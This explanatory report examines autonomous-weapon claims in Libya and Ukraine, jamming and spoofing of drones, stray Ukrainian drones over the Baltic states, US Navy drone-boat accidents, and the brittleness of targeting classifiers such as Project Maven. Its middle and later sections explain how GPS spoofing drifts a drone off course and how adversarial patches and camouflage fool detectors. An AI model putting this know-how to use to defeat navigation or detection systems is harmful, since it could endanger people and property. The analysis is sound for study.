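In the second sentence, the panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which in effect gave them a "fire, forget and find" capability. An ordinary fire-and-forget missile steers itself to a target that a person picked before launch. A weapon that can also "find" searches for the target itself. KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, defined the phrase as a weapon that can guide itself once fired, which would also describe any heat-seeking missile.

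This sentence describes what the weapons could do. A drone that does not require a link may still have one, and an operator may be using it to watch and steer throughout the attack. The panel did not say that the link was off in any particular attack.

It also did not attribute any deaths to the Kargu-2. The words "significant casualties" appear in the next paragraph, but they refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, not to his soldiers. James Vincent doubted the headlines in an analysis for the technology site The Verge, but still misread the phrase as a statement about Haftar's forces. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints his analysis.

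The sourcing is also weak. The only reference for the Kargu-2 is an annex with an infographic about the drone. A footnote to the whole subsection lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. Readers cannot tell which of these, if any, supports the claim about programming. According to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, the physical evidence consists of the remains of one Kargu-2.

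The date of the attack is also uncertain. The panel identified the drone on 27 May 2020, though The Independent reports that it may have been in use since January. The usual date, March 2020, seems to come from the offensive, which began on 27 March.

The panel had little reason to be more precise, because its job was to show that Turkey had sent weapons to Libya. Supplying a Kargu-2 breached the embargo whether or not a person controlled it.

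### Headlines, a brochure and a denial

Some of the coverage was careful. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) included the words "If confirmed", and the headline of *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, a news article archived by News Sniffer, used "may". But the headline of Business Insider's *A Rogue Killer Drone 'Hunted Down' a Human Target* (Zitser, 2021) called the drone "rogue" and added that it had attacked "without being instructed to". The panel had written that people programmed the weapons to attack, which is an instruction, so at most nobody gave a separate instruction for each target.

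STM, the manufacturer of the Kargu-2, is state-owned, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021). STM had advertised the drone as using onboard machine learning to respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." After the UN report, the company issued a denial, which Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) covered. If that headline is accurate, STM was denying a feature it had advertised. Both statements are weak evidence, because the company had a commercial reason to boast and a political reason to deny.

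Experts also disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at the University of Maryland, told Vincent that the report "heavily implies" the drones attacked using machine learning. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles took part in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute the casualties to one weapon. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concluded that it was impossible to say whether the attack had crossed a threshold.

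McDonald's reading is the safest. The report is decent evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya, weak evidence that any of them attacked without an operator, and no evidence that any killed anyone that way.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) first reported the Ukrainian claim on 10 June. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whom dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026) identifies as a co-owner of the drone company Aero Center. He was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

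By this account, a Ukrainian unit launched ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres to an assigned section of the front and then began searching for targets. The operators had no video and no way to reach the drones. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Afterwards, operators sent piloted drones to inspect the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

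Kokhanovskyy's account is second-hand. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* reports that he was not present at the test. The date is also unclear. "Two years ago" means about mid-2024, when Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar, but Kokhanovskyy placed the test during Ukrainian counteroffensive operations, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. The piloted drones could film bodies and a wrecked truck, but they arrived too late to film what had hit them, and many other weapons in use on that front could have caused the damage.

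The result also falls short of the boast. If each hit used up one drone, the inspection found no hits from seven of the ten. Kokhanovskyy said the unit's method never went into wider use, and one academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. More broadly, the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, found that both sides had trouble getting machine-learning drones to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025. They turned instead to drones that a person steers through a fibre-optic cable.

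Kyiv has not confirmed the test. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. The defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. But officials at the embassy's event said the government was talking to companies about relaxing the rules. In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* still described Kokhanovskyy's statements as "the only evidence", and nobody appears to have published a rebuttal.

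Other outlets made the claim sound firmer than it was. Wilkins's article on the same interview was headlined *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*. *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's international incident database, calls it "the first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) also used "confirmed", but added "If true". All these reports trace back to one man's statements, so they don't confirm each other. The same was true of the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003.

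Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he has reason to exaggerate what they can do. But his story contradicted the official position of the government whose embassy was hosting the event, and saying "we never implemented it more widely" was unlikely to help him sell drones. Such a test therefore probably took place. It is much less certain that the software picked out two soldiers and killed them. The claim is still stronger than the Libyan one, because somebody close to the side that launched the drones says outright that there was no link.

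### What a drone without a data link leaves behind

Better investigators might not have settled either case, because a drone that operates without human control produces few of the records an inquiry normally relies on.

| What an investigator wants to know | Piloted drone with a radio link | Drone with no link |
|---|---|---|
| What did the camera see? | The operator's station may have recorded the video | Any recording is in the drone's own memory, which its explosive may destroy |
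| Who or what picked the target? | The operator can testify, and the station may have logged the commands | The settings loaded before launch may show the area and target types, if the unit kept them |
| Was anyone in control? | The other side may have intercepted the radio signals | There are no signals to intercept |

The lack of a radio signal does not prove autonomy, because a drone piloted through a fibre-optic cable doesn't emit one either. Watching the attack would not help much, since a Kargu-2 working autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", as Kallenborn told Vincent. The difference is in the software, and UNIDIR warns that even taking a weapon apart won't always show what it can and cannot do.

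Nobody has produced records like the *Vincennes* tapes for Libya or Chasiv Yar. An inquiry would need the mission settings, the exact software version and, ideally, the images the software acted on. Small Wars Journal argues that violations are harder to verify and easier to deny without them.

The same gap would hide a malfunction. If one of the ten drones had turned back and attacked Ukrainian soldiers, the survivors would have found fragments of a quadcopter on a front full of quadcopters, and might well have blamed the Russians or a careless pilot. The lack of reported malfunctions is therefore very weak evidence that the drones worked properly.

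### Delegated and disobedient attacks

By the Pentagon's definition, neither attack would be the first by an autonomous weapon, although both stories became famous as milestones. A Patriot in automatic mode had already killed a pilot in 2003. If the claims are true, these attacks were new because software recognised people in a camera image and attacked them.

A fully autonomous attack of that kind can still follow orders completely. The ICRC, in a statement that Rešlová reprints, explains that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the precise time or place of the attack. The user still decides to launch the weapon, and usually decides where it will search and for what kind of target. This is a **delegated attack**, in which a person gives a general order and the machine fills in the details. Only a **disobedient attack** could be a rogue failure. In that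 case the machine acts against the order, for example by leaving its assigned area to hunt elsewhere even though its navigation is working.

"Without human control" means that nobody supervised the attack, but many readers took it to mean that nobody wanted it, which is how headlines about Libya came to call a programmed drone "rogue". Tom's Hardware avoided this confusion in the Ukrainian case by stating that the attack was neither an accident nor "an AI gone rogue", because people had switched on the autonomous mode on purpose.

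The four diagnostic questions lead to the same answer, that this was neither a rogue failure nor a brittle one. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones near Chasiv Yar did what their designers had built them to do. Correct input would not have prevented the deaths, because the purpose of the mission was to kill Russian soldiers. The drones did not resist correction, but this means little because no correction could reach them. Nothing in the account suggests that their software contained any representation of the people who launched them. If the ministry's ban was already in force in 2024, the unit may have disobeyed it.

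The drones could have failed in a brittle way, for example by mistaking an ambulance for an army truck. But whether such a mistake counts as a failure depends on how narrow the order is. Hitting a farmer is a failure for a drone ordered to attack only armoured vehicles, but not for one ordered to attack everything in an area, because the farmer's death follows from the order. Broad orders can therefore make a weapon look reliable, because few of its actions would count as mistakes.

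Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the debate over whether a robot killed anyone in Libya is misguided, because commanders are accountable for the weapons they use, whether or not a person supervises them. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a retreating army is likely to include both. A camera may not be able to detect that a man on the ground is unconscious. If a commander knows this and sends the drone anyway, Nasu argues, that may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is a crime even if the drone works perfectly.

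## Jamming, spoofing and software faults in drones and drone boats

The unit near Chasiv Yar reportedly deliberately sent its drones out without a radio link. More often, an enemy breaks the link or transmits false signals that lead a drone to the wrong place. Drones and drone boats also fail with no enemy involved, as happened to the US Navy three times in 2025. In most of these failures, only the vehicle was lost. A few armed drones hit buildings in countries that were not at war, but there is no public evidence that any of them selected those buildings as targets.

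### How a drone finds its way

A drone gets its position from satellite navigation. Satellites about 20,000 kilometres up send precise time signals, and a receiver works out its location by comparing how long the signals from several of them take to arrive, according to Daily Herald's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*. The signals travel 300,000 kilometres a second, so an error of a millionth of a second in one signal changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 300 metres.

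Inertial sensors measure how the drone accelerates and turns. A computer adds up these movements from the launch point to work out the drone's position, so even a small error grows during the flight. The radio link carries the operator's orders and usually sends video back. Many long-range strike drones fly most of the way without a link, following little more than a list of coordinates that people stored before launch.

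| | What it provides | What jamming does | What spoofing does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Position and time | The receiver gets no position | The receiver calculates a false position |
| Inertial sensors | Movement since launch | Nothing, since they receive no signal | Nothing directly |
| Radio link | Orders and video | The drone is on its own | The drone may obey an impostor, if the link lacks good encryption |

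When a drone is jammed, its software stops getting a usable position, so it can usually detect the jamming and fall back on the inertial sensors, but spoofing feeds it a false position without that warning.

Suppose a drone is flying north at 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres an hour, and a spoofer makes its calculated position slide west by 2 metres every second. The autopilot steers east to cancel this apparent drift. The drone therefore really moves east by 2 metres every second, while its log shows it exactly on its route:

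true sideways error = 2 m/s × time since the spoofing began

| Time | Distance flown north (km) | True error to the east (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 180 | 7.2 |
| 2 hours | 360 | 14.4 |
| 4 hours | 720 | 28.8 |

The real course is only 2.3 degrees off. Jamming can produce nearly the same figures as in the table if the drone falls back on inertial sensors whose heading is wrong by 2.3 degrees. With spoofing, unlike jamming, the attacker can choose the direction of the error.

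Navigation software can guard against spoofing by comparing the satellite position with the inertial one. It should reject a jump of ten kilometres in one second, which no drone could fly. A gradual shift is harder to catch because the inertial sensors also drift, so the software has to tolerate some disagreement between the two. Errors too small to notice become harmful when they accumulate in the same direction, as they did in Patriot's clock in 1991.

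In Trench Art's *Ukrainians erected an invisible wall*, a Ukrainian jamming specialist who uses the name Alchemist describes Russian missiles that lost satellite navigation when they crossed a belt of jammers and had to rely on their inertial sensors. Alchemist says some fell in fields, others drifted further off course the further they flew, and none reached their targets. That last claim needs confirmation from a source outside the jammers' own side.

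### Weapons that missed in Ukraine

Jamming also made some Western weapons far less accurate. The Sun Journal describes a confidential assessment of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. More than 50% of the shells hit their targets in early 2023. Within months the figure was below 10%, a drop the assessment attributed to Russian jamming. The later figure is uncertain because crews were firing far fewer shells by then and observers did not see many of them land.

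Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, had similar trouble. Some versions are loitering munitions, and Reuters' sources say about 100 of the drones went to Ukraine in 2023. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Ukraine's security service, the SSU, stopped using them in 2024 after the drones lost communication and missed their targets.

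Ghost, Anduril's small reconnaissance helicopter drone, also did badly. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites a person with direct knowledge who said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could derail flight plans. This is another case of distribution shift, and a very predictable one, because an enemy has every reason to change the conditions a weapon depends on.

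Anduril accepts part of this. It said in a statement, quoted at length in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, that Altius and Ghost struggled early in the war against electronic warfare that left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. Anduril then redesigned Ghost. It also says Altius has hit many valuable Russian targets, and Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a later delivery. The navy and the security service may have had different versions of the drone and flown them in different places, but nobody has published hit rates that would settle the question.

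These were serious military failures, but they mostly harmed the side that owned the weapons. These accounts include no case of a jammed Altius going on to attack the wrong people.

### Strike drones in the wrong country

Armed drones that keep flying after they lose their way are more dangerous. In August 2025 one came down in Estonia. The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* quotes the head of Estonia's security service, who thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had diverted from a target inside Russia.

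Such cases became common in 2026, when Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russian oil ports close to Estonia and Finland. On 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania. Two days later one hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant and another came down in Latvia. OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026) describes Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause of all three crashes and notes that the last two drones may have been heading for Ust-Luga.

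On 7 May two drones crossed into Latvia. One exploded at an oil depot in Rezekne, damaging four empty tanks, according to Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Latvia's defence minister and then its prime minister resigned. Rezekne is nearly 50 kilometres from the Russian border, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). If the drone was meant to fly just inside Russia, the example's drift of 2 metres per second would have taken almost seven hours to carry it that far, and a drift of 10 metres per second would have taken 83 minutes. The error was therefore probably either large or began early in the flight.

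On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia. Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports that this happened amid Russian spoofing and jamming, and that somebody identified the drone by eye before the jet fired, a check the Patriot crews of 2003 did not have. The incursions continued into the autumn, and Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026) reports at least four in one night in November. By early December Estonia had counted 39 entries on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on its territory.

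Russian drones stray too, though it is harder to tell which ones. About 20 flew into Poland in September 2025, and their purpose is still unknown. On 29 May 2026 a Russian drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galati and injured two people. A Romanian general, quoted in NPR's *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2*, said it was not an attack on Romania. No cause is public. The Aviationist's *Russian stray drone hits Romanian apartment building* (2026) notes that people often blame such cases on malfunction or electronic warfare.

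Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung points out that Ukraine had launched hundreds of long-range drones towards north-western Russia and that relatively few had entered neighbouring countries. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39 entries into Estonia without knowing how many drones were launched.

### Did Russia steer them there?

Lithuania's foreign minister said Russia was "deliberately" redirecting Ukrainian drones into Baltic airspace. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* reports a similar accusation from Estonia's foreign minister. Ukraine's foreign ministry agreed. Russia's foreign intelligence service accused Ukraine of preparing attacks from Baltic territory but offered no evidence.

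The officials with the closest access to the wreckage have been more cautious. RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia’s propaganda* (2026) quotes an adviser at Estonia's defence ministry, who said in April that the drones had "either strayed off course or were diverted". Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that by December the defence minister also listed human or technical errors in setting the routes as possible causes. Nothing found in the surviving parts had contradicted Ukraine's assurance that it never meant to fly through Estonia.

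Electronic warfare has also become the default explanation. When a jet shot down a drone over Latvia on 14 August, the Latvian authorities blamed Russian electronic warfare while the drone's origin was still unclear, according to *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia* (Connor, 2026). They were probably right, given how much jamming there is along that border, but a conclusion reached that early cannot have rested on much evidence from the drone itself.

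The places where the drones came down do not show intent either. Ust-Luga is so close to Estonia that a Russian unit trying only to push drones away from the port would send some of them over the border. Stronger evidence would be a recording of the false signals, or a flight log showing that they led the drone towards one particular place, but nobody has published either. Russian interference is the best explanation for most of the incursions, but the claim that Russia aims the drones at its neighbours is unproven.

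This dispute affects how the failure is classified. Ordinary spoofing corrupts the drone's estimate of its position but leaves its target coordinates unchanged, so the autopilot still steers for the port. That makes it a brittle failure. A hijacker who takes over the radio link can replace the target, which is goal subversion from outside. Deliberate redirection falls between the two, because the software would still hold the original target but an enemy would in effect have chosen where the drone went. The defences also differ. Encryption protects a drone's orders but does not stop its receiver from accepting false civilian satellite signals. A camera that compares the ground or the target with stored images does not depend on those signals.

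### Iran and the RQ-170

The most famous claim of a hijack dates from December 2011, when Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, a secret American reconnaissance drone, and said its electronic warfare specialists had brought it down. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that the specialists had jammed the drone's link, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false satellite positions until it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials said the drone had malfunctioned.

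The second half of the method is possible in principle. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas misled a small civilian helicopter drone with false GPS signals. Civilian GPS signals are open, but American military receivers can use encrypted ones that an attacker cannot simply imitate. It is not publicly known which signals the RQ-170 was using, or whether it cross-checked them. The aircraft's good condition fits a controlled landing, but a drone that has lost its link might also come down gently by itself. Iran has not released flight data that would settle the question.

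If the engineer was right, this is the clearest case of outside control in the record, but the aircraft was unarmed, and the enemy landed it rather than using it to attack anyone.

### Three bad months for the Navy's drone boats

Drones often fail without being jammed, which makes it tempting to blame jamming for failures it didn't cause. Between May and July 2025, the US Navy had three drone boat failures that didn't involve jamming.

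In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that ran Lattice, Anduril's command software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them ashore through the night, until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. Anduril said in a statement, apparently about the same event, that a software fault left several vessels needing a tow and that engineers fixed it before testing resumed.

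On 23 June a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy said the vessel had received "an inadvertent command". DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) states that a person did, but the Navy has not confirmed that.

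In July, one drone boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat from the video as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other as a GARC, made by BlackSea Technologies. Reuters' sources say a BlackSea boat also capsized the support boat in June.

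An anonymous source told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Such breakdowns are integration bugs, in which each program may work alone but the connection between them fails. The Pentagon's innovation unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. Nobody has said publicly that the company's software caused either accident.

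The three incidents show how hard it is to choose a safe default. Idling is a sensible response to confusing inputs for a boat alone in open water. But when 30 boats idle together, each becomes an obstacle, and as the July collision shows, a moving boat can hit one that has stopped. In the June accident, by contrast, the boat obeyed a command that nobody meant to give, while it was under tow and its engine didn't need to be able to start. A physical lockout during towing would have prevented the accident whether a person or a program sent the command.

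### "We do fail … a lot"

In November 2025 an aircraft released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could take flight. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters found both crashes in an Air Force summary, but their causes are not public. In an earlier accident, in January 2025, a Ghost X, the redesigned version of Ghost, spun out of control near soldiers during an exercise in Germany. Anduril traced the failure to a rotor and fixed it.

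Anduril responded to the reports by saying that failure is the purpose of testing. It wrote that "we do fail … a lot", and that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year. It said reporters had picked out a handful of setbacks and treated them as evidence against a whole industry. It compared such failures to a Starship rocket blowing up on launch, and argued that soldiers are better off with an 85% solution now than a perfect one too late.

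Much of this argument is right, but it fits some of the incidents better than others. A drone that crashes on a test range reveals a fault where it can hurt few people, and a company with no failed tests is probably not testing hard enough. But people in Ukraine already depended on the Altius and Ghost drones that struggled there. The boats in June and July were being tested, but the captain of the support boat was there to tow a vessel, not to test it, when its engine started unprompted.

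Anduril's reply also lacks a failure rate. The company said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but Reuters could not determine how many of its test flights had failed. The crashes may be isolated, as the company says, or there may be others that went unreported.

Shield AI, another American company, shows how much crash figures can depend on which flights are counted. Jeans's *Drone crashes and severed fingers* cites two people who said that more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BAT drones in the company's own fleet had crashed and been lost within 18 months. Shield AI did not comment on that figure but said its customers had had only ten mishaps since early 2025. Both numbers could be true, because a company should take more risks with its own drones than its customers take with theirs. But a former product manager also alleges that the company falsified or removed data in mishap reports.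 Shield AI says the allegations lack merit. If they are true, customers were not getting the lessons that Anduril says test failures are meant to provide.

In one V-BAT test, the fault was in perception. Two employees flew a small plane near a drone to see whether it could detect and avoid other aircraft. According to Jeans's sources, the drone did not detect them, and they had to steer out of the way. One employee's son was also in the plane.

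### Lost vehicles and wrong attacks

| Cause | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal | Altius and Ghost in Ukraine | Missed targets and lost drones |
| Probably jamming or spoofing, possibly route errors | Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland | Hits on a chimney and an oil depot; other drones crashed or NATO jets shot them down |
| Hostile deception or malfunction, disputed | RQ-170 | Iran captured the drone |
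| Software and integration bugs, with human error in at least two cases | The Navy's drone boats | A night of towing, a capsized support boat and a collision |
| Hardware fault | Ghost X in Germany | One crash |
| Not public | Altius at Eglin; the Russian drone in Galati | Two crashes; two people injured |

Only the stray strike drones damaged anything that might have been on an enemy's target list. The hits on the chimney, the oil depot and the flats were probably unintended engagements by the Pentagon's definition. But as far as anyone knows, the drone that hit the chimney was just in the wrong place when its flight ended, and no software had compared the chimney with a stored picture and mistaken it for a Russian one.

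Rezekne is a possible exception. A drone bound for Russia, during a campaign against Russian oil exports, exploded at an oil depot in Latvia. The location may be a coincidence, or the drone may have had a camera and software to detect storage tanks in the last seconds of flight. In that case, its navigation error would have led the software to mistake the Latvian tanks for its target. No public evidence supports the second explanation, but an inquiry ought to check it.

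The diagnostic gives the same result for the stray Ukrainian drones whichever explanation is correct. If an enemy fed the drone a false position or a planner entered the wrong route, the autopilot worked as designed but on bad information, and good information would have prevented the harm. If jamming left the drone with only its inertial sensors, a working satellite signal would have prevented it. Nothing suggests that the drones resisted correction or had any internal model of the people who launched them.

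Of all these machines, the Lattice boats came closest to resisting their operators, because they rejected inputs from the people trying to launch them. Strictly, though, a machine resists only when it is protecting an aim, and the boats stopped without pursuing one and were towed home.

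## Software that fails to recognise targets: Project Maven and drones in Ukraine

A drone that steers by camera can get round jamming, but its software must recognise what is in the pictures, and it often fails when the scenery, weather or enemy camouflage changes. The best-documented example is Project Maven, an American programme that has used AI since 2017 to find objects in drone and satellite images. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, Maven has detected rocket launchers in Yemen and drug boats in the Caribbean. Its published error rates are high but mostly old. In the best-known strike in which civilians reportedly died after a Maven detection, the software seems to have correctly identified what it detected.

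### How a classifier learns

An image classifier turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tank", "lorry" and "nothing of interest". A detector does this for many parts of a larger picture and draws a box round each object it finds. Both calculate their scores from the pixels using millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

To train a classifier, people first label thousands of pictures. The training program runs each picture through the classifier, measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It goes through the whole collection many times.

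Because nothing in this procedure defines a tank, the classifier learns whatever patterns separate the labels in the training pictures, including accidental ones. If every tank in the collection stood on sand, the classifier may treat sand as part of the evidence for a tank. Engineers test the classifier on pictures they held back from training, but these often come from the same flights, so the accidental patterns still predict the labels and the test doesn't expose them. Snow, a different camera angle or a camouflage net can then break patterns that looked reliable, which is a simple case of distribution shift.

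The classifier also reports a confidence for each label, usually by converting its raw scores into percentages. Suppose a picture scores 4 for "missile launcher", 1.5 for "lorry" and 0 for "nothing of interest". Then

confidence in "launcher" = e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹·⁵ + e⁰) = 54.6 ÷ 60.1 ≈ 91%

The three percentages have to add up to 100, even if the picture shows something that is not on the list, such as a crane. The software could therefore label a crane as a launcher with 91% confidence. The figure measures how much better the picture fits one label than the others, based on patterns learned in training. Engineers can check whether labels with 91% confidence are right 91% of the time, but the result holds only for pictures like the ones they checked.

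### Confidently wrong, and fooled by a cardboard box

The US Air Force ran into this problem in 2021 with an experimental targeting program. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that the Air Force trained the program to find a single missile seen at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

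*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* calls the change in conditions a subtle tweak. It was subtle to a person, who knows that a missile is the same object from any side, but in pixels a long body on wheels had become a narrow rectangle. The test changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so it cannot show which hurt performance more. The number of pictures behind the 25% figure is not public.

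An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. In a test that Scharre recounts in a 2023 book, engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days training a robot's software to detect people, using a team of Marines. Eight Marines then tried to touch the robot undetected. Business Insider reports that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind fir branches. The software detected none of the eight. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* notes that the Marines needed only a day to work out their methods. The software had learned to recognise walking Marines, and its training pictures did not include a box moving along the ground.

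Adversarial patches are a more technical form of disguise. The attacker leaves a trained classifier's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a small printed pattern to increase the classifier's error, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce it. In 2017 researchers at Google made a sticker that caused a classifier to label a banana as a toaster. In 2019 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium hid people from a common detector by having them hold a printed square in front of their bodies.

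Both results are old, as are the Air Force and DARPA tests, and the software involved is obsolete. Patches are also hard to use in war because the attacker needs the target software or something close to it, and the pattern has to work at many distances and in changing light. There appears to be no documented case of a printed patch defeating a weapon in combat. Using branches and nets requires no knowledge of the software, and armies already have plenty of both.

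### When most alarms are false

A detector can do very well in testing and still produce mostly false alarms in the field, even if the pictures themselves don't change. As with Patriot's shootdowns in 2003, the cause is a low base rate, meaning that real targets are rare. In a hypothetical example, designers test a missile-launcher detector on 1,000 pictures of vehicles, half of them launchers. An army then uses it over a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers.

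| | Test pictures | Region, same conditions | Region, after snowfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 500 | 9,980 | 9,980 |
| Share of launchers it detects | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Share of other vehicles it wrongly flags | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Correct alarms | 475 | 19 | 12 |
| False alarms | 10 | 200 | 499 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 2% | 91% | 98% |

The detector is unreliable mainly because launchers are rare, and this is a problem even without snow. Snow more than doubles the false alarms and makes the detector miss eight of the 20 launchers. Engineers can raise the confidence required for an alarm, which removes some false alarms but makes the detector miss more launchers.

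Human review only partly corrects these errors. Suppose an analyst looks at all 511 alarms after the snowfall, approves 90% of the real launchers and rejects 95% of the false alarms. The approved list would then contain about 11 launchers and 25 other vehicles, so more than two-thirds of it would still be wrong. A hurried analyst would do worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with Maven's output: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

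### How accurate is Maven?

The most widely quoted figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data was heavily weighted towards desert settings.

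These reports don't explain exactly what the 60% measures. If it is the share of real objects that Maven found, it doesn't measure false alarms. Kraus reports that in Maven's early period in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong. Both figures could be true of one system. For example, a detector that finds 60 of 100 vehicles and also flags 70 rocks and sheds has found 60% of the vehicles, but 54% of its detections are wrong.

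Analysts can still benefit from the software, even though it recognises 60% of objects and they recognise 84%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss an object only 0.40 × 0.16 = 6.4% of the time. Their misses are probably related, since fog hinders both, but during an early raid in Somalia Maven picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, and its first users soon disconnected it. Manson explains one reason in Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The software examined each frame of video separately, so the marker on an object flickered on and off. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a truck in 80% of frames misses it in six frames every second. The software also marked far too many things. A Maven contractor then worked with the analysts to adjust the software,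 and the analysts began to find it useful for some tasks.

Engineers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so distribution shift cannot fully explain this poor start. Immature software and a bad fit with the military's older computers seem to have mattered as much.

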